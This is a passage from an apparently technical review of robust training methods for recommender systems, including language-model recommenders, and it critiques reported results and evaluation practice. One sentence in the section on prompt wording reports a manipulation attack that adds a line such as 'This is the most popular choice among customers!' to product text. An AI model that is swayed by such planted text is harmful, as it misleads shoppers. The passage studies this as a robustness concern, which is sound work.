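In *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) model what the previous recommender displayed by training GRU4Rec and SASRec on the displayed items and combining their predictions with item popularity. They use the resulting distribution as the centre of a KL set. The robust loss then lowers the scores of unchosen items that the previous recommender would probably have displayed.

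They tested the DRO method on ZhihuRec and Tenrec, two datasets that record the items users were shown as well as those they clicked. With SASRec, Recall@20 rose from 10.4% to 14.4% on Tenrec and from 2.4% to 5.0% on ZhihuRec. With GRU4Rec, it rose only from 7.4% to 7.5% on Tenrec and fell from 2.3% to 2.0% on ZhihuRec. Propensity weighting with capped weights did better than DRO for GRU4Rec on Tenrec, at 8.0%.

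These figures are weak evidence about performance under a shift in exposure. Yang and colleagues split the data by user, so the test clicks came from the same system as the training clicks. To correct for this, they weighted each test case by $1/\rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the item's simulated exposure probability. Full correction requires $k=1$, but they used $k=0.1$ to limit the variance. An item with one hundredth of another's exposure should count 100 times as much, but with $k=0.1$ it counts only 1.6 times as much. The evaluation is therefore close to an ordinary test without shift, and most of SASRec's improvement probably reflects better accuracy on unshifted data.

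The evidence for the exposure model itself is also unreliable. Yang and colleagues report 18 scores as evidence that combining the recommenders simulates exposure better than using either one alone. All 18 also appear in another table as scores for GRU4Rec's recommendations on Tenrec with ordinary training and two kinds of propensity weighting, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong.

### DRO on graphs

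Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Graph-based Recommendation System*, apply DRO to LightGCN, a graph recommender that repeatedly replaces each user's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of the items the user chose. They prove that each step reduces a penalty on the distance between linked users and items. Their method, DR-GNN, replaces that penalty with its worst case over a KL set around each user's nominal distribution, which is uniform over the items in the user's history.

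The worst-case distribution gives more weight to the items that fit the user's profile least. Suppose Ana has bought a tent, a stove and a novel, and their similarities to her profile are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If we ignore an adjustment for the number of links, a temperature of 0.5 raises the novel's weight from 33% to 71%. The distributions in a KL set cannot give weight to items outside her history, so Wang and colleagues also link each user to some similar items the user has not chosen.

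The proved bound on the robust penalty is vacuous for realistic histories. For a user with 25 purchases, 1,000 candidate models, a temperature of 1 and 95% confidence, its finite-data term is about 67, while the loss it applies to never exceeds 6. The bound also concerns distances between users and items, not ranking quality.

Wang and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. DR-GNN had the highest scores on all four datasets with a popularity shift. On Gowalla, a log of visits to places, NDCG@20 rose from 0.037 with LightGCN to 0.052. The added links alone raised it to 0.039 and the robust weights alone to 0.049, so most of the gain came from DRO. The results under other shifts were weaker. On the Food dataset, where the test set was each user's latest 20% of interactions, NDCG@20 rose only from 0.043 to 0.044. On MovieLens-1M, split in the same way, an earlier method that reduces the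 weight of popular items scored slightly higher than DR-GNN.

Zhao and colleagues compared DRGO, their method and the most elaborate of these systems, with LightGCN and ten other methods under all three kinds of shift. DRGO had the best score in every comparison. On KuaiRec's full table, its Recall@20 was 19.7%, compared with 12.7% for DR-GNN and 11.2% for LightGCN.

DRO's contribution to these results is less clear. Zhao and colleagues removed the denoising model, the entropy term, and the user and item features one at a time. On Yelp2018, a set of business reviews resampled by popularity, Recall@20 fell from 1.68% to 1.40%, 1.41% and 1.51% respectively. Most of the improvement over LightGCN, which had a recall of 0.35%, remained each time. They did not remove the robust objective in this test. The closest comparison is their trial with a single user cluster, where group weights have no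 effect. Accuracy rose as the number of clusters increased from one to five and fell with more.

### Noise attracts the weight

Zhao and colleagues designed DRGO because plain DRO can shift weight towards noisy data. They divided the users in Yelp2018 into an active 90% and a less active 10%, then added a group of false interactions equal to 10% of the data. During training, LightGCN with DRO shifted its weight towards the false interactions. In a second test, they varied the amount of noise and found that LightGCN with DRO did worse than plain LightGCN once noise passed 20%.

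The KL weighting rule explains why. In the earlier example, mainstream users had a loss of 0.2 and niche users a loss of 0.6, in a ratio of nine to one, and the rule gave niche users 30% of the weight for 10% of the records. If accidental clicks with a loss of 1 make up 20% of the log, they get 74% of the weight at the same temperature of 0.30. Niche users then have 8% of the records and get only 8% of the weight. The rule gives more weight to any record with a high loss, whether the model serves the user badly or the record is wrong.

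The 20% threshold comes from one dataset with artificial noise, so it is not a general limit. The loss on false records also matters, because those that a model fits easily get little weight. DR-GNN's extra links reduced the damage from noise in the first set of tests, but when Zhao and colleagues replaced up to 25% of the real links with false ones in another, DR-GNN lost more accuracy than the other two baselines.

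### Robust selection of a list

A system can also apply DRO after training, when it selects a list from its predicted ratings. Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection*, borrow this approach from finance, where an investor chooses a portfolio without knowing the returns. Their nominal distribution has mean $\hat\mu$, the predicted ratings, and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, an estimate of how the ratings of different items vary together. The ambiguity set contains all distributions whose mean and spread stay within limits $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$.

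The total rating of a list is a sum, so only the mean affects its expected value, and the worst case has a simple form. If $x$ is 1 for each selected item and 0 for the rest, the worst-case total is

$$\hat\mu\cdot x-\sqrt{\min(\kappa_1,\kappa_2)\;x^\top\hat\Sigma\,x}.$$

The second term penalises the standard deviation of the list's total rating, so it favours items whose ratings do not rise and fall together. Suppose a shop must select two items for Ana, with predicted ratings of 4.5 for a tent, 4.4 for a stove and 4.1 for a novel. Each rating has a standard deviation of 1. The ratings of the tent and the stove have a correlation of 0.9, and the novel's rating is uncorrelated with both. If both limits are 0.1, the worst-case total is 8.28 for the tent and the stove and 8.15 for the tent and the novel, so the shop selects the tent and the stove. If both limits are 1, the totals are 6.95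 and 7.19, so the novel replaces the stove.

Yanagi and colleagues compared their model with two earlier portfolio methods on MovieLens, Yahoo! R3 and BookCrossing. At the same accuracy, the new model's lists spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, and each list took a few seconds to compute. More diverse settings were less accurate on MovieLens and BookCrossing but more accurate on Yahoo! R3.

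However, they did not test any distribution shift. They split each user's ratings at random and built each list only from items that the user had rated in the test set. Their diversity measure counts how often the system recommends each item across all users, so it does not measure how varied one person's list is.

### Invariant learning and domain adaptation

InvCF is an invariant method for popularity shifts. It tries to separate what a user likes from how popular an item is, with the help of a second model that recommends by popularity alone. Both graph studies used it as a baseline. In Wang and colleagues' popularity tests, its NDCG@20 was higher than LightGCN's on Gowalla (0.040 against 0.037) and Yelp2018 (0.0144 against 0.0136), but lower on Douban, a set of reviews from a Chinese website (0.074 against 0.079), and on Amazon-Book (0.021 against 0.023). In Zhao and colleagues' tests,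 it did worse than LightGCN on both Yelp2018 and Douban. Both groups had competing methods and may have tuned InvCF less carefully than its inventors would have.

Other results suggest that invariance lowers recall when there is no shift. InvPref infers environments from the log and tries to separate stable preferences from those that vary between environments. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on Douban, its recall under a popularity shift was 0.93%, compared with 0.49% for LightGCN. On data without shift, its recall was 1.44%, compared with 4.91% for LightGCN. A service would need to expect a severe shift before accepting that loss.

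The pattern is similar in Lin and colleagues' comparison. In all three datasets, InvRL, an invariant recommender that uses item features, had higher recall than CLCRec on new items and lower recall on known items. In the Micro-video data, InvRL's recall was 7.5% on new items, compared with 6.2% for CLCRec, and 9.0% on known items, compared with 11.4% for CLCRec. InvRL and CLCRec are different models, so the invariance penalty may not be the only cause. But discarding features that vary between environments would have this effect, since those features help with familiar items while conditions stay the same.

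Besides DAMF, Saito developed a domain adaptation method described in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2020). Two recommenders learn from the biased ratings and predict ratings for unrated pairs. The method keeps only the predictions on which they nearly agree. A third recommender trains on these artificial ratings and makes the final predictions. In Saito's experiments, this method was less sensitive to the choice of propensity model than weighting alone. But agreement between the first two recommenders is weak evidence that they are right, because both learn from the same log. Like self-training, the method therefore cannot correct the error in the expensive-tent example.

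### How far to trust the comparisons

By 2020, image recognition researchers had similarly developed many specialised methods that each seemed to beat ERM. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared such methods on DomainBed, a testbed they built to give every method the same datasets, network designs and tuning effort. Carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods, and none beat it by more than about one percentage point on average. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because nobody can tune on a future distribution.

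ERM received less tuning than DROS in the recommender experiments. Yang and colleagues searched five values of one penalty for every model, and for DROS they also searched 11 temperatures and five weights for the robust term. That allows 275 combinations for DROS and five for ERM. When two methods are equally good, the one tried with more settings tends to have the higher best score. This alone is unlikely to explain the large gains from DROS, but it could explain the smallest ones. With Caser, a convolutional network, DROS had an HR@20 of 4.77% on YooChoose, compared with 4.65% for the softmax baseline. Another table in the same paper gives 4.71% for DROS.

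The choice of settings may also rely on knowledge of the test shift. Wang and colleagues measured the KL divergence between item frequencies in their training and test sets, and found that datasets with a larger divergence needed a lower temperature. This agrees with the theory, but an operator cannot use the relation to set the temperature because future item frequencies are unknown. The chronological split for DROS is more realistic because the validation data come from between the training and test periods, so they contain some of the shift without revealing the test period. In the DRGO experiments, the validation data come from the same pool as the training data and lack the deliberate shift, so tuning on them would favour settings that work when nothing changes. Tuning on the shifted data instead would use knowledge of the test shift to choose the settings.

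Authors usually report relative gains, which can look very large when the baseline is low.

| Method and dataset | Ordinary model | With the robust method | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROS, RetailRocket | 6.86% | 13.08% | 6.22 | 91% |
| DROS, YooChoose | 3.89% | 5.06% | 1.17 | 30% |
| Exposure-based DRO, Tenrec | 10.44% | 14.39% | 3.95 | 38% |
| Exposure-based DRO, ZhihuRec | 2.31% | 2.00% | −0.31 | −13% |
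| TDRO, Amazon | 1.06% | 1.30% | 0.24 | 23% |
| DR-GNN, Yelp2018 | 2.21% | 3.22% | 1.01 | 46% |
| DR-GNN, Food | 5.85% | 5.92% | 0.07 | 1% |
| DRGO, Yelp2018 | 0.35% | 1.68% | 1.33 | 380% |

The metric is HR@20 in the DROS rows and Recall@20 in the others. The ordinary model is GRU4Rec for DROS and for exposure-based DRO on ZhihuRec, SASRec for exposure-based DRO on Tenrec, CLCRec for TDRO, and LightGCN for the two graph methods. DRGO's relative gain on Yelp2018 is by far the largest in the table, but its top-20 lists there still contain fewer than 2% of users' test items.

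Testing without a shift helps to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a method that improves accuracy equally with and without a shift may simply be a better recommender. Zhao and colleagues ran such tests on DRGO. On Yelp2018 without a shift, DRGO reached a Recall@20 of 12.1%, compared with 9.1% for LightGCN. This gain of 3.0 percentage points was more than twice the gain under the shift. On the Food dataset, the gain was 0.1 points without a shift and 0.9 with one, which is better evidence of robustness.

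Some of these figures contain errors or unexplained choices. For Food without a shift, Zhao and colleagues report that DRGO's recall was 5.30% for the top 10 items and 5.24% for the top 20, but under the usual definition, a longer list cannot have lower recall. For Douban without a shift, they report that DRGO improved recall by 1.7%. That figure compares DRGO's 5.98% with SimGCL's 5.88%, but another baseline in the same table, AdvInfoNCE, scored 6.22%.

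Zhao and colleagues' test of DR-GNN is the closest thing to a replication, because it used three of the datasets that DR-GNN's inventors had used.

| Recall | LightGCN, tested by Wang and colleagues | DR-GNN, same tests | LightGCN, tested by Zhao and colleagues | DR-GNN, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018, popularity shift | 2.21% | 3.22% | 0.35% | 0.76% |
| Food, time shift | 5.85% | 5.92% | 4.04% | 4.36% |
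| Douban, popularity shift | 7.23% | 9.05% | 0.49% | 0.38% |

In both studies, DR-GNN did better than LightGCN on two of the three datasets. On the third, Douban, it did better in Wang and colleagues' study but worse in Zhao and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues' version of Douban had 61,788 users and 10.4 million interactions, and they counted every rating as a positive response. Zhao and colleagues' version had 8,735 users and 354,933 interactions, and they kept only ratings of four or more. The reversal could come from the smaller dataset, the stricter definition of a positive response, the way each group resampled the items or the tuning of DR-GNN. Finding out which would require running both methods on the same split with the same tuning budget.

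## Offline experiments on language-model recommenders

Researchers test language-model recommenders on many of the same datasets and constructed shifts as conventional recommenders, but two differences affect how to interpret the results. A language model generates an item as a string of tokens, so a robust method can reweight parts of a title as well as whole purchases. The model has also been trained on a large body of text before it is given the log, and some of its accuracy may come from that training.

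### Group DRO over the tokens of a title

In *Does LLM Focus on the Right Words?*, Wang and colleagues describe a fault in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that they call context bias. They measured the influence of each part of the prompt by removing it and recording how much the output changed. Before SFT, the task description and the customer's past purchases had roughly equal influence. After SFT, the task description had 4.69 times as much influence as the purchases on Amazon's toy data and 6.58 times as much on its clothing data. The tokens already generated for a title gained influence in a similar way.

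They also sorted items into five equal groups by the probability the model assigned to each title when the prompt contained no purchase history. About 80% of the model's top recommendations came from the group with the most probable titles, which held about 20% of the test items. That group's share of the top recommendations grew during training.

Wang and colleagues trace context bias to the task description, which appears in every training example. Because this text is always the same, it carries no information about what a particular customer will buy. A model that relies on it has mostly learned how common each title is, so context bias probably overlaps with popularity bias. That would fit the results of several studies, cited in the June 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, in which fine-tuning strengthened popularity bias.

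Their remedy, GDRT, applies group DRO to tokens. It first replaces the purchase history with "N/A" and records the probability of each token in the purchased item's title, given only the task description and the tokens before it. It then clusters all the training tokens by the logarithm of this probability into 2, 5 or 10 groups. During training, with the history restored, it computes each group's average loss $L_g$ and minimises

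$$\sum_g q_g L_g,\qquad q_g=\frac{e^{L_g/\tau}}{\sum_{g'}e^{L_{g'}/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the example shop lists the stove as "camp stove". Without Ana's history, the model might give "camp" a probability of 0.02 and then "stove" a probability of 0.7, so the two tokens go into different groups. Suppose also that the easy group holds 80% of all tokens, with an average loss of 0.5, and the hard group holds the other 20%, with an average loss of 2. SFT gives the hard group 20% of the weight, while GDRT with $\tau=1$ gives it 82%, so each hard token counts 18 times as much as an easy one. At $\tau=0.1$, the lowest temperature in the experiments, the easy group gets almost no weight.

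The objective corresponds to a KL set around equal group weights. In this example the radius is 0.22, and the worst-case loss is an upper bound for every mix in which hard tokens make up at most 82% of the text. This would cover a shift towards items with unusual titles, as long as the distribution and losses of tokens within each group stay the same. It does not cover new items, a change in Ana's tastes, or a fashion for the atlas that makes the same history lead to a different purchase.

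The main experiments used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. DROS, the conventional robust recommender, was one of the baselines.

| Amazon dataset | DROS, NDCG@10 | SFT, NDCG@10 | Best competitor, NDCG@10 | GDRT, NDCG@10 | SFT, HR@10 | GDRT, HR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | 1.18% | 1.58% | 1.75% | 2.03% | 3.30% | 4.05% |
| Clothing | 0.53% | 0.63% | 0.75% | 0.96% | 1.56% | 2.46% |
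| Books | 0.84% | 1.03% | 1.12% | 1.45% | 2.28% | 2.44% |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 24.29% in NDCG@10 over the best competitor, or 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in absolute terms. On Books, GDRT placed few additional correct items in the top ten but ranked many more in the top five. HR@10 rose by only 0.16 points over SFT, while HR@5 almost doubled, from 1.16% to 2.26%. Training with GDRT took about as long as SFT.

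These results show that GDRT improves accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that it improves robustness. The test data come from the latest 10% of the purchase sequences, so they contain whatever shift occurred naturally. Nobody measured the size of that shift, and there is no comparison without one. MSL, a change to the loss that is unrelated to DRO, helped more than GDRT did. It leaves out of the loss any token that could not continue the title of a real item. On Toys, NDCG@5 was 1.18% with SFT, 1.52% with GDRT and 1.98% with MSL. Combining GDRT and MSL gave 2.53%, so the two improvements are at least partly separate.

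The reason for GDRT's gain is also uncertain. The first token of a title has no earlier title tokens to help predict it, so many first tokens probably fall into the hard groups. First tokens also strongly affect which item the model recommends. GDRT may therefore work by concentrating training on the point where titles diverge. Grouping tokens by their position in the title would test this, but the experiments do not include that comparison. They also tested a method that reweights items to reduce popularity bias, and its NDCG@10 was below that of SFT on Toys and Books.

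### An invariance penalty for preference training

CausalDPO adds an invariance penalty to DPO. For each batch, a linear layer compresses the language model's internal representation of every example into a shorter vector. DBSCAN then clusters these vectors, and each cluster counts as an environment. An example belongs partly to every environment, in the proportions

$$p_{ik}=\frac{e^{-D_{ik}}}{\sum_j e^{-D_{ij}}},$$

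where $D_{ik}$ is the distance from example $i$ to the centre of cluster $k$. An example at distances of 1 and 3 from two centres belongs 88% to the first and 12% to the second. The penalty then compares the model's outputs across these environments.

Zhao and colleagues describe this as backdoor adjustment, a causal method that averages predictions over environments, weighted by how common each is. Their published algorithm has no separate step for this averaging, so the environments affect training only through the penalty. If DBSCAN finds only one cluster in a batch, there is nothing to compare and the method reduces to DPO.

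Unlabelled data cannot guarantee that such clusters separate the right conditions, but Zhao and colleagues found some signs that they did. In plots of the learned representations, clusters followed item popularity on Yelp2018 and time on MovieLens-10M, matching the shift tested on each dataset.

The experiments used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the best competitor separately for each measure.

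| Shift and dataset | Best competitor, HR@10 | CausalDPO, HR@10 | Best competitor, HR@20 | CausalDPO, HR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, Yelp2018 | 1.02% | 1.53% | 1.64% | 1.79% |
| Time, MovieLens-10M | 0.55% | 0.61% | 0.87% | 1.02% |
| Exposure, Book-Crossing | 0.59% | 0.64% | 0.98% | 1.08% |
| Popularity and time, Yelp2018 | 0.51% | 0.53% | 0.76% | 1.51% |
| None, MovieLens-10M | 0.77% | 0.79% | 1.03% | 1.12% |
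| None, Book-Crossing | 1.70% | 1.77% | 3.12% | 3.28% |

Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement of 17.17%, which is the mean over HR and NDCG at 10 and 20 for the first three rows. They state a gain of 24.06% for MovieLens-10M, but their table shows 15.8%, and the overall average comes to 17.17% only if the 15.8% figure is used.

On data without a shift, CausalDPO improved the same four measures by an average of 7.8% on MovieLens-10M and 8.7% on Book-Crossing, compared with 15.8% and 13.4% on data with a shift. It therefore seems to help more under a shift, although about half or more of the relative gain also appears without one.

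The exposure test is weak evidence. It depends on how people would respond to books they never rated. Book-Crossing does not contain those responses, so Zhao and colleagues used predictions from matrix factorisation instead. A recommendation can therefore count as correct because another recommender, trained on similarly biased ratings, predicts that the user would like the book.

The ablation study, which removes one part of the method at a time, raises a larger question about the results. The table shows its results alongside those from the separate test of ordinary DPO and those of the best competitors in the main comparison.

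| HR@10 under shift | Yelp2018 | MovieLens-10M | Book-Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without fine-tuning | 1.32% | 0.46% | 0.27% |
| SFT only | 1.47% | 0.55% | 0.52% |
| DPO | not reported | 0.43% | 0.19% |
| CausalDPO | 1.53% | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| Best competitor | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.59% |

Even without fine-tuning, the language model beat every competitor on Yelp2018. SFT raised its HR@10 to 1.47%, and CausalDPO added only 0.06 points, bringing it to 1.53%. Most of the difference between 1.53% and 1.02% therefore does not come from the invariance penalty. BIGRec, a competitor that also relies on SFT, scored only 0.77%, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain why their SFT model did almost twice as well. Their MovieLens-10M figure for CausalDPO differs between tables, at 0.58% in this comparison and 0.61% in the main one.

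On the other two datasets, DPO scored lower than SFT alone, and CausalDPO scored higher than both. The penalty appears to offset the drop in scores that DPO causes, at least with the single randomly chosen rejected item used in these tests. The gain for the extra training time therefore depends on the baseline. On Book-Crossing, CausalDPO took 2,971 seconds per pass through the data, 19.7% longer than DPO, and improved the four measures by an average of 206% over DPO. Its HR@10 was only 23% higher than that of SFT alone, which skips the preference stage.

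The comparison with Dr.DPO, which uses DRO to protect DPO against noisy preferences, is hard to interpret. On Book-Crossing, Dr.DPO's HR@10 was 0.39%, twice that of DPO. On MovieLens-10M, its reported HR@10 was 0.17%, well below DPO's 0.43%, but its reported NDCG@10 was 0.20%. NDCG cannot exceed the hit rate at the same list length, so at least one of Dr.DPO's two MovieLens-10M figures is wrong.

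### Language models that assist another recommender

A language model can also improve the data for a conventional recommender. InvGCLLM does this for LightGCN, the graph recommender from the earlier experiments. In *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first train a network to give each user-item link a stability score. They cluster the less stable links into environments and penalise differences in the loss gradient between environments.

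The method then selects the links with the highest and lowest scores and passes them to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains the user's history, a description of the item and the score. The method removes the low-scoring links that the model confirms are spurious, and the model can also propose new links. This produces a cleaned graph and a second graph of only the removed links. Training pulls each user's vector towards the version from the cleaned graph and away from the version from the removed links. LightGCN makes the final recommendations, so the shop does not have to run the language model for every visit.

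| Shift and dataset, NDCG@10 | LightGCN | InvCF | Best competitor | InvGCLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, Douban | 7.81% | 7.79% | 9.37% | 12.69% |
| Popularity, Amazon-Book | 2.35% | 2.37% | 3.39% | 4.32% |
| Time, MovieLens-1M | 20.57% | 21.61% | 23.82% | 25.47% |
| Exposure, Yahoo | 7.49% | 7.57% | 8.24% | 9.48% |

InvGCLLM's NDCG@10 was 7% to 35% higher than the best competitor's. Its Recall@10 was only 3% to 13% higher, so much of the NDCG gain came from ranking the right items higher within the top ten. InvCF, the invariant method for popularity shifts, was again close to LightGCN on three of the four datasets.

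Liang and colleagues also replaced the language model's edited graphs with those of ordinary contrastive learning, which does not use a language model. Accuracy fell on all four datasets, which is evidence that the edited graphs help. But they report no test without a distribution shift, so the edits may help by removing noise that lowers accuracy with or without a shift.

The edits also carry a risk for people with varied tastes. The example prompt asks whether an item fits the interests shown in the user's history. If Ana has bought a tent, a stove and a novel, the language model may label the novel spurious even if she enjoys it. DR-GNN, the robust graph method, instead gives more weight to the items that fit a user's profile least. Both methods improved on LightGCN under popularity shifts, so those results do not show how a recommender should treat unusual purchases.

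Kaur and Shah (2024), in *Efficient and Responsible Adaptation of Large Language Models for Robust Top-k Recommendations*, use a language model for users whom the conventional recommender serves badly and keep the conventional recommendations for everyone else. For each user, they pair relevant items with irrelevant ones and measure how often the recommender ranks the relevant item higher. A user counts as weak if this share is below a threshold and the user has rated few items. The language model receives a weak user's rated items, ordered from most to least preferred, and ranks a set of candidates.

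This system gives weak users a second model, whereas group DRO gives them more weight in one shared model, which can make that model worse for everyone else. The choice of users also suits language models. Kaur and Shah cite earlier work in which conventional sequence models improved with longer histories while language models got worse, and other work in which language models ranked candidates less well when the prompt contained more than 20.

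Kaur and Shah report that their approach made recommendations about 12% more robust across groups of users on three datasets. However, a weak user receives the language model's list only if it is better than the conventional one, and in a live service this is unknown until the user responds. Some of the improvement could come from this selection. If two lists each put a relevant item first half the time, independently, then picking the better list after seeing the results gives a relevant first item 75% of the time. The printed rule for identifying inactive users is also wrong, because it selects users who have rated a large share of the items, and these are the most active users.

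### Frequent updates in place of robust training

Robust training is meant to prepare one model for changes that have not yet happened. A shop could instead update its model often. Fully retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, but low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 is the product of two thin matrices that together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

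The shop could train a new adapter every month and keep the old ones, then reuse last December's adapter this December instead of relearning the season. In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest this kind of continual learning as future work, as a way to correct a recommender without erasing what it has already learned. They give no measurements comparing it with robust training.

Updates can be enough when the mix of users changes slowly. Take the two models from the discussion of DRO's radius. Model A has a loss of 0.2 for mainstream users and 0.6 for niche users, and model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.45. B has the lower average loss once niche users exceed 40% of the total. Suppose their share starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points a month. A shop that checks every month can switch to B soon after the crossing, and until then A's average loss is at most 0.005 higher than B's.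 Choosing B at the start as a precaution would add 0.075 to the average loss in the first month.

The advantage disappears when change is sudden. If a lockdown raises the niche share from 10% to 70% overnight, A's average loss is 0.62−0.14 = 0.48 and B's is 0.405, and the shop incurs the extra loss until it collects new data and retrains the model. The model also cannot learn from updates about items that the shop still does not display.

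### Domain adaptation and the state of the field

The June 2026 survey covers more than 200 studies of trustworthy recommendation with language models, but has little on distribution shift. It describes two methods in detail. DRDT prompts a language model to analyse a user's preferences step by step through their history, so that it can account for changes in those preferences. Lusifer uses language models to simulate users whose tastes change, and trains conventional recommenders on the simulated behaviour. Neither description includes an ambiguity set, an invariance condition or a bound on the loss after a shift.

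Wang and colleagues mention DRO, IRM and domain adaptation only as theories that researchers could apply to these recommenders to obtain guarantees. GDRT and CausalDPO already use versions of DRO and IRM as training methods. Their survey gives no such example for domain adaptation, but it is about trustworthiness, so it may leave out work on transferring recommenders between shops or countries.

Fine-tuning a general language model on a shop's log is sometimes called domain adaptation too. It uses the shop's recorded purchases, whereas the classical theory concerns a target domain with only inputs available. To apply that theory, the shop could estimate the divergence between current purchase histories and those in the old log. But on the first day that the atlas is in fashion, customers' histories look the same as before. The estimated divergence would be close to zero even though the best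 recommendation had changed, and the change would affect only the joint error.

### Unknown pretraining data

Developers of language models seldom publish all their training data, so researchers cannot rule out that it included a test set. In 2024, Meta released the Llama models that Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned. The public datasets in these experiments are at least ten years older. The Book-Crossing ratings date from 2004, MovieLens-10M from 2009 and the Amazon data from 2014. The pretraining text could therefore include the ratings themselves or the accompanying reviews.

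Pretraining can spoil a test that splits the data by date, even if the pretraining text does not include the ratings. The split prevents a conventional recommender from learning about the test period, but a language model from 2024 was also trained on what people wrote about the films after the split date, including which ones remained popular. When a shop predicts next month's purchases, no such text exists yet, so its results may be worse than the benchmark suggests.

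The cause of the 1.32% hit rate on Yelp2018 without fine-tuning is hard to identify. The model's pretraining data may have included text about the businesses. The test may also have favoured the model, because all items in it are about equally common and, according to the survey, language models without fine-tuning favour popular items less than conventional recommenders do. On the other two datasets the same model scored below SASRec, a conventional recommender, so any advantage from pretraining did not extend to all three datasets.

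Comparisons between two methods that start from the same language model are more reliable, because both have the same information from pretraining, but memorisation could still bias them. A method that changes the model less during fine-tuning may preserve more of what the model memorised about the test items, and could then look more robust than it is. Testing on purchases made after the pretraining data end would avoid this problem. Replacing item titles with invented names would also hide memorised facts, but it would remove legitimate information too, such as that stoves are useful to campers.

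### Prompt wording and open-ended output

Conventional recommenders take user and item identifiers as input, whereas language models take text, and small changes in that text can alter which items they recommend and in what order. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments with two other prompt templates, GDRT outperformed SFT every time, but the size of its advantage depended on the wording. Its relative gains in NDCG@5 were 17% and 22% on Toys, and 15% and 58% on Clothing.

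The order of candidate items in a prompt can also affect recommendations, as some models favour items near the beginning. The survey also describes attacks that add a sentence such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" to a product description to change how often the system recommends the product. A shop could accidentally cause a similar shift by rewriting its catalogue. Neither GDRT's groups nor CausalDPO's clusters guarantee protection against such a change, because both methods learn from the wording in the training data.

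A language model that generates text freely may also produce the title of an item that does not exist. BIGRec replaces the generated text with the most similar real item. Constrained beam search, which the GDRT experiments used for all the language models, allows only tokens that lead to a real title. Other systems represent each item by a short code instead of its title, or compare the model's internal representation with those of the items.

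The procedure for turning generated text into catalogue items affects measured accuracy. If the model writes "folding camp kettle" and the shop stocks only an ordinary kettle, BIGRec's approach can match the invented title to the ordinary kettle and so produce a correct recommendation. With constrained search, the model cannot write the invented title and may choose an item other than the kettle. Hit rates for robust methods are therefore directly comparable only if the papers reporting them use the same procedure.

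Language models have an advantage with new items because they work with text. If the shop adds "sleeping bag" to the permitted titles, the model can recommend it at once, because its training text described what sleeping bags are for. A conventional model that identifies items only by number has no data on the item until someone buys it. However, the robust objectives do not ensure that the new item gets a suitable probability, because GDRT reweights tokens from logged purchases and CausalDPO compares outputs for logged choices.

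## Shift measured in deployed recommenders

Most of the offline experiments used public datasets, and many used artificial shifts. Companies can measure the shift in their own logs and compare two systems on live users. Their measurements show how fast behaviour changes and whether real conditions meet the theorems' assumptions.

### How far behaviour drifts

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ELBO_TDS*, measured drift in three types of feature used in product search at Shopee, an online marketplace: statistics, such as an item's click-through rate (the share of displays that lead to a click); sequences, such as a user's past purchases; and categories. All three fluctuated over time. In later tests, simulating the fluctuations improved the model most for statistics and least for categories, which suggests that statistics vary the most.

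To measure the fluctuations, Zhu and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For most items, the three-day average click-through rate had a coefficient below 4, which they call stable. This is a loose standard, because a quantity that is zero on 15 days out of 16 has a coefficient of only 3.9. To compare whole distributions, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

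$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln2\approx0.69$ for distributions with no cases in common. Zhu and colleagues report that the daily changes did not add up to a large divergence. They propose that, within a "manageable time window", stable factors determine users' preferences and items' characteristics, while temporary factors such as promotions cause fluctuations around this stable core. If so, the future distribution would stay within a fixed distance of the core, and DRO could use that distance as its radius.

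Later measurements give this hypothesis less support. *Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the first study, compared each day at Shopee with a fixed reference day and found that the JSD kept rising. *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2021) found the same pattern for item popularity in three datasets. The fluctuations may be bounded over a few days, but neither study found a level at which the drift stops.

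*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) measures how drift affects accuracy at Spotify, using music and podcast histories from 2015 to 2025 for a sample of about 10,000 users. The model, HSTU, predicts the next item in a sequence. It was trained on data up to January 2022 and not updated after that.

| Time after training | NDCG@50, relative to the start | HR@50, relative to the start |
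|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 year | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 3 years | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The model lost about 8% of its accuracy in the first month and only another 3 to 4 percentage points in the rest of the year. New tracks and podcasts arrived every month, and a model without updates has no data on them, so changes in taste are probably not the only cause.

### Why Shopee chose data augmentation

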